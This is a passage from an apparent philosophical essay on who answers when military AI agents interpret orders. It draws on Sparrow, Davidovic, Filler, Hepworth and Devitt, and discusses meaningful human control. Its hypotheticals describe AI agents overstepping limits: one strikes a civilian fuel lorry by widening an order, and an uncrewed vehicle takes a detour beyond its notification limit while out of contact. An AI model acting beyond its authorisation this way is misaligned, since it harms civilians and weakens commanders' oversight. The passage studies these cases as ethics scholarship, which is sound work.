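The argument's other premises are about as strong when the agent infers intent as when it executes orders literally. The victims' claim to have someone answer for the harm doesn't depend on how the agent interprets orders, and an agent that interprets them subtly is no easier to punish.

Intent inference makes Sparrow's conclusion harder to reach in one respect. He defines a fully autonomous agent as one that acts on ends it has in some sense chosen, and contrasts it with one whose actions follow from the ends of others. The machine that bombed the prisoners had its own reasons. The agent at the bridge was serving the commander's purpose, so a critic could say that its strike was the commander's in a way that the bombing was not. Gap theorists can reply that the agent served its own reconstruction of that purpose.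 That reply is persuasive when the reconstruction differs greatly from what the commander wanted, but less persuasive when an agent told to prevent resupply attacks a load of fuel.

### Davidovic's argument about language-model agents

Sparrow wrote about machines that did not yet exist. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, makes a related argument about agents built on language models. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Her main cases are data fusion, which merges reports from many sensors and sources into one picture, and battle management, which assigns drones, aircraft and other assets to tasks. Her example of existing technology is Lattice, a command system made by the defence company Anduril. She notes that there is no public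 evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core, so her argument is partly about where such systems are heading.

She identifies four features that make these agents useful and argues that each moves authority from people to software. She distinguishes normative authority, the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, from epistemic authority, the right and duty to form the beliefs those choices are based on.

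Initiative is the ability to act, and to decide when to involve a human, without instruction. Older systems ask for human input at points that engineers fixed in advance. A language-model agent that is unsure of a target can send another sensor, or continue with lower confidence because tree shade made a similar vehicle look a different colour last time. Even if engineers write an explicit rule about when to ask, the model interprets that rule. The authority to act and the authority to decide when to involve a human therefore both shift to the agent.

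An agent that interprets can draw conclusions from messy, conflicting material. Drone footage may show four vehicles while a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks. The agent may treat the mismatch as a clue, whereas older software would average the figures or discard some. This gives the agent more authority over what the evidence means. It also makes the system more opaque, because users can't easily tell how the model reached its conclusion and a language model's output is partly random.

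A goal-oriented agent divides a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as circumstances change. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might set sub-goals for surveilling the area, identifying threats and intercepting them, then rearrange these when a new aircraft appears on radar. Davidovic argues that in doing so the agent reconceives what the commander and even the developer intended, and so takes over normative authority.

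Dynamic memory lets the agent use earlier observations and decisions when it handles new ones. It might mark an area as low-threat, then raise the threat level six hours later because new radar data resembles a pattern that once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to a human observer can therefore produce different responses. If the result looks wrong, the observer may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted on information the observer didn't have.

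Davidovic then asks what human involvement is supposed to achieve. UN drafts on autonomous weapons call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and people support that demand for different reasons, including safety, human dignity and the need to attribute responsibility. She proposes a minimum requirement that should satisfy all of them, which is that human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. By an explanation she means an ordinary account of the factors people would mention first if asked why events went as they did.

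Data fusion is often the reason a force struck one target and not another. Davidovic argues that if an agent has taken over the initiative and interpretation in data fusion, human judgement no longer explains the choice of target, and that use of the agent fails her test.

She answers three objections. One is that people exercise enough judgement when they design and test the agent. She agrees that humans needn't make every decision, but thinks their judgement can be too remote from an outcome to explain it. When an agent makes its own sub-goals and changes its plan based on its memory, both the developer's and the commander's intentions are too far removed from the outcome to explain it.

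Critics may also propose that people monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions at such speed without another AI tool, which would also have to do some interpreting. She leaves open whether having people supervise that second tool would provide enough oversight.

The remaining objection is that a human still approves the strike. Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen near a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the error. A commander who approves a target based on information an agent selected is in a similar position. Sparrow raised the same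 worry earlier about fighter pilots who rely on software to label aircraft as friendly or hostile.

The analogy is convincing about where the error came from, but the two cases differ in who can be held responsible. An inquiry into the strike would trace the error to software rather than to someone who can be disciplined or prosecuted, like the police officer in the wrongful charge case.

Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. She allows that other uses of AI agents may be compatible with human control. But she considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing and oversight, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from an outcome, and keeping some parts of the software free from interpretation by a language model. She regards a final sign-off as "window-dressing"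 when human judgement no longer contributes anything.

### How far the argument carries over to orders

Two of Davidovic's examples involve spoken orders. In one, a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to work out which. The commander's wish is clear, so the agent has to interpret only the evidence. The other is an order to maintain air superiority, where the agent has to work out what the order requires and keep revising its answer. Her argument applies most strongly to the second kind of order, especially when the agent is changing its sub-goals during a mission faster than anyone could review them.

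The view applies less well when an agent interprets an order once, before acting on it, because an officer can check that interpretation. If the commander at the bridge approves "all vehicles carrying fuel, including civilian ones", human judgement explains why the lorry was a target, and this use of the agent passes Davidovic's test on that point.

Much of her argument also counts against literal execution. An agent that uses a language model to decide what its cameras show takes over the same epistemic authority even if it follows the order's wording strictly. Only her point about reconceiving the commander's intent clearly distinguishes the two designs.

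The result of Davidovic's test also depends on which question investigators ask. The commander's judgement explains why armed drones were at the bridge before six o'clock, but it does little to explain why they hit this lorry and let another vehicle pass. Davidovic would presumably want an explanation of the particular strike, but she gives no rule for how specific it must be.

### Four kinds of gap

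So far, "answering for" a death has mostly meant taking the blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that culpability is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved in a wrong has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their conduct to one another. A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain their decisions to a body such as a parliament or court. An active responsibility gap arises when people fail to recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

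They do not compare literal and interpretive agents, but their categories suggest the following comparison.

| Gap | Literal execution | Intent inference | Effect of inferring intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame falls on the commander who knew the definitions, or on whoever wrote them badly | Everyone may have a good excuse for the agent's reading | Widens the gap |
| Moral accountability | The commander can point to the words and definitions | The commander can explain the purpose, but perhaps not the choice of target | Widens the gap, unless the commander approved a back-brief |
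| Public accountability | Discretion moves to the people who write definitions | Discretion moves to the people who train and configure the model | Leaves it roughly unchanged |
| Active responsibility | The commander has to learn the definitions and think of exceptions | The commander has to think through the purpose and its limits | May narrow the gap |

The entry on public accountability rests on a pattern that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe in government offices. Officials who dealt directly with citizens used to have wide discretion. Software moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private companies whose work the public can't easily inspect. Either kind of military agent would shift a commander's discretion in the same way. An inquiry could read a written definition more easily than a trained model, but it would still need to find out who set it, as with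 the Patriot's criteria.

The effect of intent inference on active responsibility is the least certain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but break the law because they were poorly trained or their superiors pressured them. If an agent needs to be told the purpose of a mission, the commander has a reason to think about that purpose and which harms would defeat it. But the commander might instead leave that thinking to the agent.

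Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the culpability gap as new and intractable. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms for which no individual was clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still take the gap seriously, because people with ready excuses have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. They also cite John Danaher's warning that people who want someone to blame may settle on a scapegoat.

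### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as follows. If a harm can be traced to human beings, they are responsible for it. If it can't, and the machine can't appropriately be blamed either, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame, and there is no gap.

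Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technologies. Punishing the guilty is only one of many ways people hold one another responsible. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he writes that people often call others to account to help them learn and to discourage further harm. After the strike on the lorry, an army could demand an explanation from the commander and the manufacturer, retrain the commander, and make the manufacturer change its software. It could do all this without showing that either deserved to suffer.

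In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think that Tigard and Sparrow largely talk past each other. Sparrow assumes that facts about people, such as what they controlled, determine whether they are responsible, and that others may hold them responsible only if those facts are in place. On this view, a gap exists when the required facts are missing. Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that being responsible depends instead on the human practice of holding one another responsible, which includes resentment, gratitude and demands for apology. A gap is then at most a sign that the practice hasn't yet adapted.

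Even so, the dilemma doesn't refute Sparrow's conclusion. Sparrow argues that an army should not use a weapon if nobody could fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes, which doesn't require finding a culprit where there is none. Tigard concedes that nobody could fairly answer in such a case by claiming that the demand for blame would be mistaken. They still disagree about whether an army wrongs people by arranging to kill them in a way that leaves nobody to answer for it. Sparrow's appeal to the victims and their relatives gives a reason to think that it does, and the dilemma doesn't address that reason.

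The other half of the dilemma, that responsibility can often be traced to people, is a bigger problem for the gap view. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Oimann and Tollon also discuss, claims that a commander who can't control a particular harm still controls the risk of it. If that is enough for blame, the commander at the bridge may be responsible for sending an agent that could misread the order. Matthias rejected a similar argument from error statistics, because knowing how often a machine errs doesn't tell the operator what it will do this time. But people blame a driver who takes a corner too fast without knowing whom the car will hit, so requiring the operator to foresee the machine's specific behavior seems too strict as a general rule.

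Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a position between these. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller admit that AI may create some gaps in culpability, but compare these with bridges that collapse despite reasonable precautions. Society accepts such failures if engineers have made them as rare as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet established what precautions are reasonable for AI, and that this is the point in dispute.

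### Lieutenants reinterpret orders too

Armies that practise mission command have relied on subordinates to interpret orders for more than a century. A commander who tells a lieutenant to prevent resupply can't be sure what the lieutenant will do about a fuel lorry, but nobody concludes that mission command leaves deaths for which no one answers. If unpredictable interpretation were enough to create a responsibility gap, human armies would have many such gaps. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, makes a broader argument of this kind against Sparrow, that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

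Gap theorists answer that an AI agent, unlike a lieutenant, takes over some of the commander's discretion without taking over the responsibility for it. Nicholas Carroll makes this contrast in *Moral Machines on the Battlefield* (2026), published on The Forge, an Australian defence website. He writes that in ordinary operations an inquiry can usually trace an action to a person or group, whereas machines "cannot bear responsibility". In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz gives a reason to think this is more than a matter of finding someone to punish. She notes that the word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and argues that responsibility is a relation between persons, in which those who use force answer to those it affects.

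A minority of philosophers think machines could share the responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends that possibility, and Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. Even if they are right, it's unclear what a grieving family would gain from blaming a language model, or how that would make the army more careful.

The contrast with human subordinates is real, but gap theorists can overstate it. If every report indicated that the lorry was supplying enemy tanks, an inquiry might completely excuse a lieutenant for making a reasonable mistake, and then nobody would deserve blame for that death either. The difference is that the lieutenant is a person who had a duty to think about the lorry, and the inquiry can judge his reasoning and decide whether he fulfilled that duty.

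Sparrow's child soldiers are a closer comparison, since they too exercise discretion without being able to answer for it. Most people would blame the adult who armed the child, and might blame whoever armed the agent for the same reason. But that blame is for sending the child or the agent into battle at all, and it would be just as deserved if no civilian had died.

### Who answers for the fuel lorry

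Suppose the lorry at the bridge was carrying fuel for a hospital generator. Sparrow ruled out any confusion in his machine's orders, but this case depends on what the order meant. A literal agent would have let the lorry cross. If the fuel had then reached enemy tanks, someone could at least have asked the commander why the order covered only military vehicles.

Whether the strike leaves a responsibility gap depends on what people knew beforehand. If the commander's training had made clear that the agent would go beyond the wording of an order, the commander could easily have foreseen an attack on a civilian lorry, since any officer knows that armies need fuel. A few more words in the order would have prevented it, so the commander was careless and there is no gap. If the manual had promised that the agent would never widen an order, the agent didn't work as specified, and under Matthias's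 own rule the inquiry turns to the manufacturer.

The gap view is strongest when nobody was careless. Imagine that two nights earlier, a drone followed a civilian tanker of the same make to an enemy armoured unit, and the agent stored the observation, which the commander never saw. Without that memory, the agent would have spared the lorry, as it had spared every civilian vehicle in exercises. The engineers can say the army asked for an agent that uses past observations. The testers can say they ran hundreds of trials with civilian traffic, and the commander can say that nothing in those trials gave any warning.

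A lieutenant who remembered the tanker and ordered the same strike would have to defend the inference to a superior, who might find it reasonable or reckless. If the agent made the inference, investigators could perhaps reconstruct it from the agent's logs and conclude that treating one tanker as evidence about another was reckless, but they would still not have found a person who was reckless.

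## The view that whoever delegates answers for how the order is read

Several writers on command think an inquiry into the fuel lorry should judge the decision someone made to let software interpret the order, since there may be no human interpreter who could have been reckless. Under mission command, a commander is already accountable for trusting a particular lieutenant to interpret an order, and these writers see no reason for the commander to be less accountable if an AI agent takes the lieutenant's place.

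The tool view works only if the agent adds nothing to the order. Defenders of the delegation view can accept an agent that adds a good deal, as long as someone with authority chose to allow this and had good grounds. They therefore expect a person to answer for the result whether the agent infers the intent behind an order or executes it literally.

### The captain asleep in her cabin

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler uses a ship's captain as a model. Under US Navy regulations, a commanding officer is responsible for the ship even when absent from the bridge. If the crew's negligence causes a collision while the captain sleeps, the navy relieves her of command. Filler infers that a commander who delegates execution to subordinates or automated systems remains responsible. Any accountability gap around military AI would then come from what an institution chose or neglected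 to do rather than from the technology.

Filler calls the captain's responsibility absolute, which suggests that she answers for any collision simply because she is captain. But Filler also writes that leaders are not punished for every failure, and that they lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. On that account, an inquiry must find out whether the captain prepared her crew badly.

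Gap theorists could accept that responsibility comes with the post and still object, as Sparrow does, that punishing the officer is unfair. Removing a captain is less unfair than imprisoning her, since she accepted the command on those terms and loses only the command. To show that a commander deserves blame, defenders of the delegation view must find a fault in how the commander delegated.

Filler's standard is that a commander should know the limits of an AI system's training data, its blind spots and the ways it fails before authorising it. A commander who cannot explain when the system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". Suppose an algorithm trained on data from cities flags certain behaviour as hostile, and an army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. Filler would blame the person who relied on the system's certification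 without considering the new setting.

Filler thinks a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody can understand, and that it is wrong to use any system in a setting where its behavior is unpredictable. If an agent's way of inferring intent is too opaque to predict, the commander does wrong by deploying it at all. Filler also thinks a commander must answer for rejecting a well-constrained AI system that would have spared civilians.

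### Control over what one sets in motion

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives the view a basis in moral theory. He argues that a commander controls the risk of a harm, and uses this to defend the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The commander at the bridge did not choose the lorry, but could have kept the drones on the ground or given them a narrower order.

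This kind of control means the commander may be to blame, but it does not prove that the commander is. Every officer who sends out a patrol has the same control over whether the patrol makes mistakes. Whether the officer did wrong depends on how great the risk was, what the officer knew about it, and what the mission could achieve.

Wood makes a similar point with ordinary weapons. Someone who fires blindly into the air cannot know where the bullets will land, but still controls the gun and is grossly negligent in using it. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting accepts some chance that civilians are inside. Both control what they set in motion, but not everything that follows. Wood adds that users must be competent, meaning that they know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results and limit them.

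Wood was writing about weapons that follow parameters set in advance, but one variation on his office thermostat example comes close to inferring intent. In it, the thermostat estimates how warm its owner feels, allowing for sunshine and clothing. If the owner is wearing a thick sweater when a colleague who falls ill in the cold visits, the thermostat cools the room, and Wood still holds the owner responsible.

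In the fuel lorry case, as with the thermostat, a device served its user's inferred wishes at someone else's expense. But a thermostat can only make a room a few degrees warmer or colder, and its owner has probably watched it do so for months. An agent told to prevent resupply has far more ways to do so, and a commander may be using it for the first time in that kind of terrain.

Wood worries more about software that gives advice. When a machine makes the first recommendation, people tend to trust it over themselves and stop making real decisions, even though they still press the button. This is a problem for designs in which the agent proposes an interpretation and the commander's approval is supposed to make it the commander's own. If Wood is right, a commander who sets strict limits and then loses contact may exercise more judgement than one who approves a series of suggestions.

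### Which principles of command fit a machine

Hepworth and colleagues base their account of delegation directly on mission command. Under what they call meaningful human command, a person states the intent, and the machine acts on its own within it. The usual alternative is an operator who watches the system and can intervene. They think this fails when an enemy jams the link, and that it gives up the speed armies want AI for.

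They compared command doctrine from NATO and five countries and examined whether a machine can meet the principles that recur most often. The "Yes and No" answers they report come from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army. They then revised his answers.

| Principle | Bunker's answer | Revised answer from Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Still no |
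| Risk acceptance | Yes | Still yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set limits |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in the sense of functional confidence |

Some of these answers depend on giving the principle a less demanding meaning. The machine counts as sharing the commander's understanding if it has a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no established way to measure whether a machine has such a model, because existing studies measure what people understand about the machine. A commander therefore has to delegate without a good test of whether the agent understands the purpose. The answer for risk acceptance is "yes" because software can calculate risks and act on the result, although a machine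 has nothing to lose if the outcome is bad.

The evidence for the revised answers is also thin. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent progress in AI, but they rely mainly on their own story about a fictional vehicle that performs well. The story illustrates how mission command could describe a relationship between a person and a machine, but it isn't evidence that any existing agent meets the principles.

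### A seven per cent detour

In their story, a soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences make evacuation by air too dangerous. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the soldier to surgical care. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. The order ranks concealment above speed. If a deviation adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle gives a back-brief and sets off.

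Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3% to the journey. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The way round would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, which fails because it is in a communications dead zone. Its software allows more discretion when the link is lost, and the vehicle starts the detour at once. The notification reaches the commander when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves. The soldier arrives at the field hospital.

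Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as initially unapproved, and as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human team. The order was looser than that description suggests, because it required the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation but not to wait for permission. It also did not specify what to do if a message failed. The vehicle's software decided both points based on the mission's purpose. An agent that followed the order literally would probably have stopped at the tree with a casualty on board.

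If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander's approval would be a poor basis for assigning responsibility, because the vehicle had already started the detour when the approval came. The approval matters only for what happened afterward, and only if the commander could still have done something better, such as sending the vehicle back.

Under the delegation view, the inquiry examines the earlier decisions. Using the vehicle seems reasonable, since no aircraft could come and a traditional evacuation would have taken more soldiers from the fight and put them in danger. Giving no instruction for a lost link is harder to defend if the commander knew that the route had dead zones. However, the breach of the limit might not have mattered much, because the difference between 5% and 7% of a forty-minute journey is 48 seconds.

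The people who designed and certified the vehicle set it to use more discretion when it lost contact. If the commander had learned about that setting in training, sending the vehicle meant accepting it. If nobody had told the commander, the designers and certifiers would bear more of the responsibility.

Hepworth and colleagues' account of accountability is less specific. They say that controls spread across a team secure accountability at the level of the unit, and they argue that a chain of human decisions always lies behind the use of such a system. But people can contribute to a result without any of them being at fault, and a family that asks who was responsible may not accept "the unit" as an answer. Hepworth and colleagues also aim to shape how the machine chooses, rather than to predict everything it will do. Filler's standard is stricter, because it requires a commander to understand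 the system well enough to foresee its effects within reason.

### Directives signed in advance

A written record of what the commander accepted would make the delegation easier to judge. S. Kate Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes such a record, called an advance control directive. It adapts the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise authorise a machine's actions in advance for a period when nobody can supervise it.

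Devitt wants commanders to do their thinking in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down a fast exchange of cyberattacks so people could follow each decision, and speed up a long underwater patrol to keep them alert. The commander would then sign a directive covering the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The directive would also separate the behavior the manufacturer designed from the behavior the commander authorized. More senior commanders would have to understand the main points of each directive under them and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

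The signature alone would not make the commander morally responsible. Devitt borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine, where a patient's agreement is not valid if doctors left out something important. A commander who receives only some of the facts, chosen to suit someone else's agenda, has not made a free decision and cannot be morally responsible for the outcome.

The two versions of meaningful human command give the machine very different amounts of discretion. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, the commander states a purpose and the vehicle interprets it on the way. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many options and approved decision paths, and assumes that the machine cannot depart from them. Most of the interpreting would happen before the mission began, so the machine would come close to executing a very long order literally.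 Under Devitt's version, the vehicle could have gone round the fallen tree without permission only if its orders already covered a blocked track and a dead radio.

Devitt acknowledges that medicine is a discouraging precedent. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much research has found little connection between them and the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to discuss enough possibilities beforehand. Devitt hopes for better results with machines because people can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind. This doesn't address the main cause of the medical failures, since a battlefield can change as quickly as a patient's condition.

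Commanders who issue a directive are also answerable for anything the directive leaves out. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so would reveal its position. Commanders who never considered the question would have to answer for the vessel's inaction, just as they would for an attack. Devitt uses Australia's existing controls on weapons to show what a directive could include, but Australia has not adopted the idea.

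### The people who teach an agent to read orders

A commander who delegates interpretation to an agent also relies on the agent's developers, because training affects how literally the agent takes an instruction and when it requests clarification. The commander can add instructions, but the agent will also interpret those the way it learned to in training.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its published constitution of January 2026 in training. The document directs Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goal behind a request, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. At the bridge, a policy like that could determine whether the lorry crosses. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so it is not evidence of how a model built specially for an armed force would read an order.

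*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to Sparrow, defends holding developers responsible even for weapons that learn. It argues that programmers control when and how a weapon learns, and that they can predict its "non-local" behavior, roughly its overall pattern rather than each move. The argument resembles Himmelreich's about commanders. A developer who trains an agent to look past the wording of orders can foresee that it will sometimes attack things nobody mentioned, though not that it would attack this lorry.

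Filler divides responsibility along similar lines. Developers answer for limitations and biases they could have foreseen, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules that govern it. Filler insists that this division assigns the burden to those with authority without diluting it. That is true only if investigators can tell what each party contributed to a failure. When an agent interprets a commander's vague wording according to a developer's training, both contributed to the interpretation, and either could blame the other for the error.

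Civilian law sometimes moves responsibility away from the user. A policy brief by the European think tank interface describes British law on self-driving cars, which makes the manufacturer or software developer directly liable for offences that result from the way the car drives itself. Users delegate the driving when they tell the car where to go, but the law protects them from liability for how the car interprets the road because they have no effective control.

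Unlike that passenger, a commander receives training, can set limits on a mission, and is choosing to use force against other people. An article in Lawfare offers a closer comparison. It argues that although developers are best placed to find and fix defects in AI, it makes little sense to blame only them when a doctor uses a tool knowing its error rate. A commander who knows how often an agent misreads orders is in the doctor's position, while one from whom the army has withheld that information is closer to the passenger.

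It is harder to tell who delegated when one agent directs others. Srinivasan (2026) accepts that people cannot disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy, but thinks the law needs further rules for cases where agents from different developers combine without human authorisation. One option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless the evidence shows otherwise. The Pentagon's orchestrator, which directs vehicles from different makers, would be an obvious candidate for this rule, although Srinivasan is writing about civil liability.

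In practice, developers may not be held responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by the law and policy site Just Security on 2 December, finds that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, reaches a similar conclusion and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Both articles concern AI agents in general. If developers are at least as hard to hold liable when their customer is an army, the commander may face consequences for a failure that Filler would assign partly to the developer.

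### Delegating without trust or punishment

Commanders can delegate to people partly because both sides have something to lose. A lieutenant wants to keep the commander's confidence and stay out of prison, and the commander can rely on that. An AI agent has no career to protect, and Sparrow argued that nobody can meaningfully punish it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust has no equivalent with machines. Critics can therefore argue that sending an agent is not the kind of delegation mission command assumes, and that the doctrine's rules about responsibility do not apply to it.

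Hepworth and colleagues reply that one-way confidence may be enough. In their story, the commander relied on the army having trained, tested and certified the vehicle months beforehand. Relying on tests works best for tasks that resemble them. But an agent that infers intent is useful mainly when an order must be carried out in a situation nobody planned for, so its test record provides the least evidence about the cases in which a commander most needs confidence in it.

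A commander can also trust a machine for the wrong reason. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers may see it as loyal, like a military dog, when it is following the sergeant because of a quirk in how its algorithm weights familiar data. A commander who trusted the vehicle because of this behavior would still not know how it interprets orders.

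Defenders of the view have a better reply to the objection that an AI agent cannot be punished. The threat of prison cannot deter a guard dog, which is a reason to expect more care from its owner. Likewise, if an agent cannot fear a court martial or feel shame, the commander has to restrain it by limiting when and where it operates and what it targets. The agent's inability to be punished therefore strengthens the case for holding the commander responsible, but only if the commander was free to impose those limits.

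### The moral crumple zone

Commanders often lack that freedom. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

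Applied carelessly, a rule that the delegator always answers would let superiors shift blame onto the officer who gave the order. Suppose the ministry bought the agent, headquarters ordered every unit to use it, and the manufacturer fixed the settings that determine how freely it interprets orders. A captain at the bridge then gives the agent a one-sentence order by radio. Everyone above the captain could cite the record of that order to avoid responsibility.

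Two defenders of human responsibility recognise the danger of blaming people who had little control. Drawing on a concept from Elish, Devitt concludes that a sane and capable soldier is not responsible for a decision if their part in it has shrunk so far that they no longer have the freedom, awareness or ability to act that responsibility requires. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they had too little knowledge or control, leaving operators accountable even though they had no practical way to intervene.

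The best answer is that the captain chose the words of the order, but headquarters delegated their interpretation to a machine when it made the agent compulsory. An inquiry should therefore ask whether the captain could have refused to use the agent, narrowed its discretion, or found out how it interprets orders. If the captain could do none of these, the blame belongs to the people who could. This protects the captain, but it also means that the delegator may be someone other than the order-giver, even a committee that met years earlier. The inquiry would then have to divide blame within a large organisation, a difficulty this view seemed to avoid.

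### Sending the agent to the bridge

The strike on the fuel lorry is hardest to account for when it resulted from a stored observation that the commander never saw. Defenders of the delegation view would examine the decision to send an armed agent that could change its interpretation of an order in this way, so they do not need to find anyone who judged the lorry recklessly.

Suppose the commander had learned in training that the agent used stored observations, and could have required it to ask before striking any civilian vehicle. That requirement would have been a small burden while the link was working. A commander who left it out to save time accepted the risk of a strike like this one, much as Wood's grenadier accepts that civilians may be in the building, but with a weaker excuse. The commander deserves some blame, although nobody could have predicted that particular strike.

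If the manufacturer did not disclose that stored observations could widen an order, the commander did not consent to that, and the manufacturer bears more of the responsibility. If headquarters disabled the option to ask because it expected jamming, the officers who made that choice were the ones who delegated the decision about civilian vehicles. They would have to explain why the agent was to strike rather than let the vehicle pass when it could not reach anyone.

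In another version of the case, everyone took reasonable care. The army understood the agent's memory and tested it, the commander restricted the strikes to a road that civilians had been told to avoid, and stopping the fuel mattered enough to justify the remaining risk. On this evidence, the commander would not deserve blame for the driver's death, but would still have to explain the decision to superiors and to the driver's family, and might lose the command.

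## How meaningful human control judges literal and interpretive agents

To judge whether a commander delegated carefully, an inquiry needs a standard for how much control the commander should have kept. In debates about autonomous weapons, that standard is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough control over the use of force to be answerable for it. There are at least two developed accounts of what this means. On the informed-decision account, a person has control by deciding to use a weapon whose effects they can foresee. On the reasons account, people have control if the weapon's behaviour responds to their reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it. The informed-decision account favours literal execution, but sticking to the literal order can be a failing under the reasons account.

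### Deciding with enough information

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed a similar idea in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, drawing three requirements from how people control existing weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the use is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must make effective control possible.

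These requirements do not oblige anyone to steer a weapon or be able to recall it, and a soldier who fires an ordinary missile often can do neither. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for Article 36, describes a process that runs after launch without human involvement, inside an "envelope" of time and space. Sensors produce data, software analyses it, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. Whoever starts the process can therefore control the result only by knowing the conditions and limiting the envelope.

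A literal agent changes neither the conditions for attack nor the envelope it operates in. It applies its stored definition of "military vehicles" at one bridge until 0600, and a commander who has read the definition can say beforehand what kinds of vehicle it will attack. After the commander has lost contact with it, an agent that infers intent may add fuel lorries to the conditions, or extend the envelope past 0600 because supplies are still coming. On the informed-decision account, a commander who knew the definition had control of the literal agent that hit the ambulance, and used that control badly, but did not control the interpretive agent's choice of the fuel lorry.

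Meaningful human control favors literal execution only because its effects are usually easier to know in advance, so it can favor an interpretive agent when they are not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on fixed criteria, but they had little control because they did not know how badly those criteria fitted the war they were in. By contrast, a commander who approves a back-brief listing "vehicles carrying fuel" has made an informed decision, however the agent arrived at the list.

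### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the reasons account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do when their actions come from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems of people and machines, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

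- **Tracking:** The system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It does not matter how many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect.
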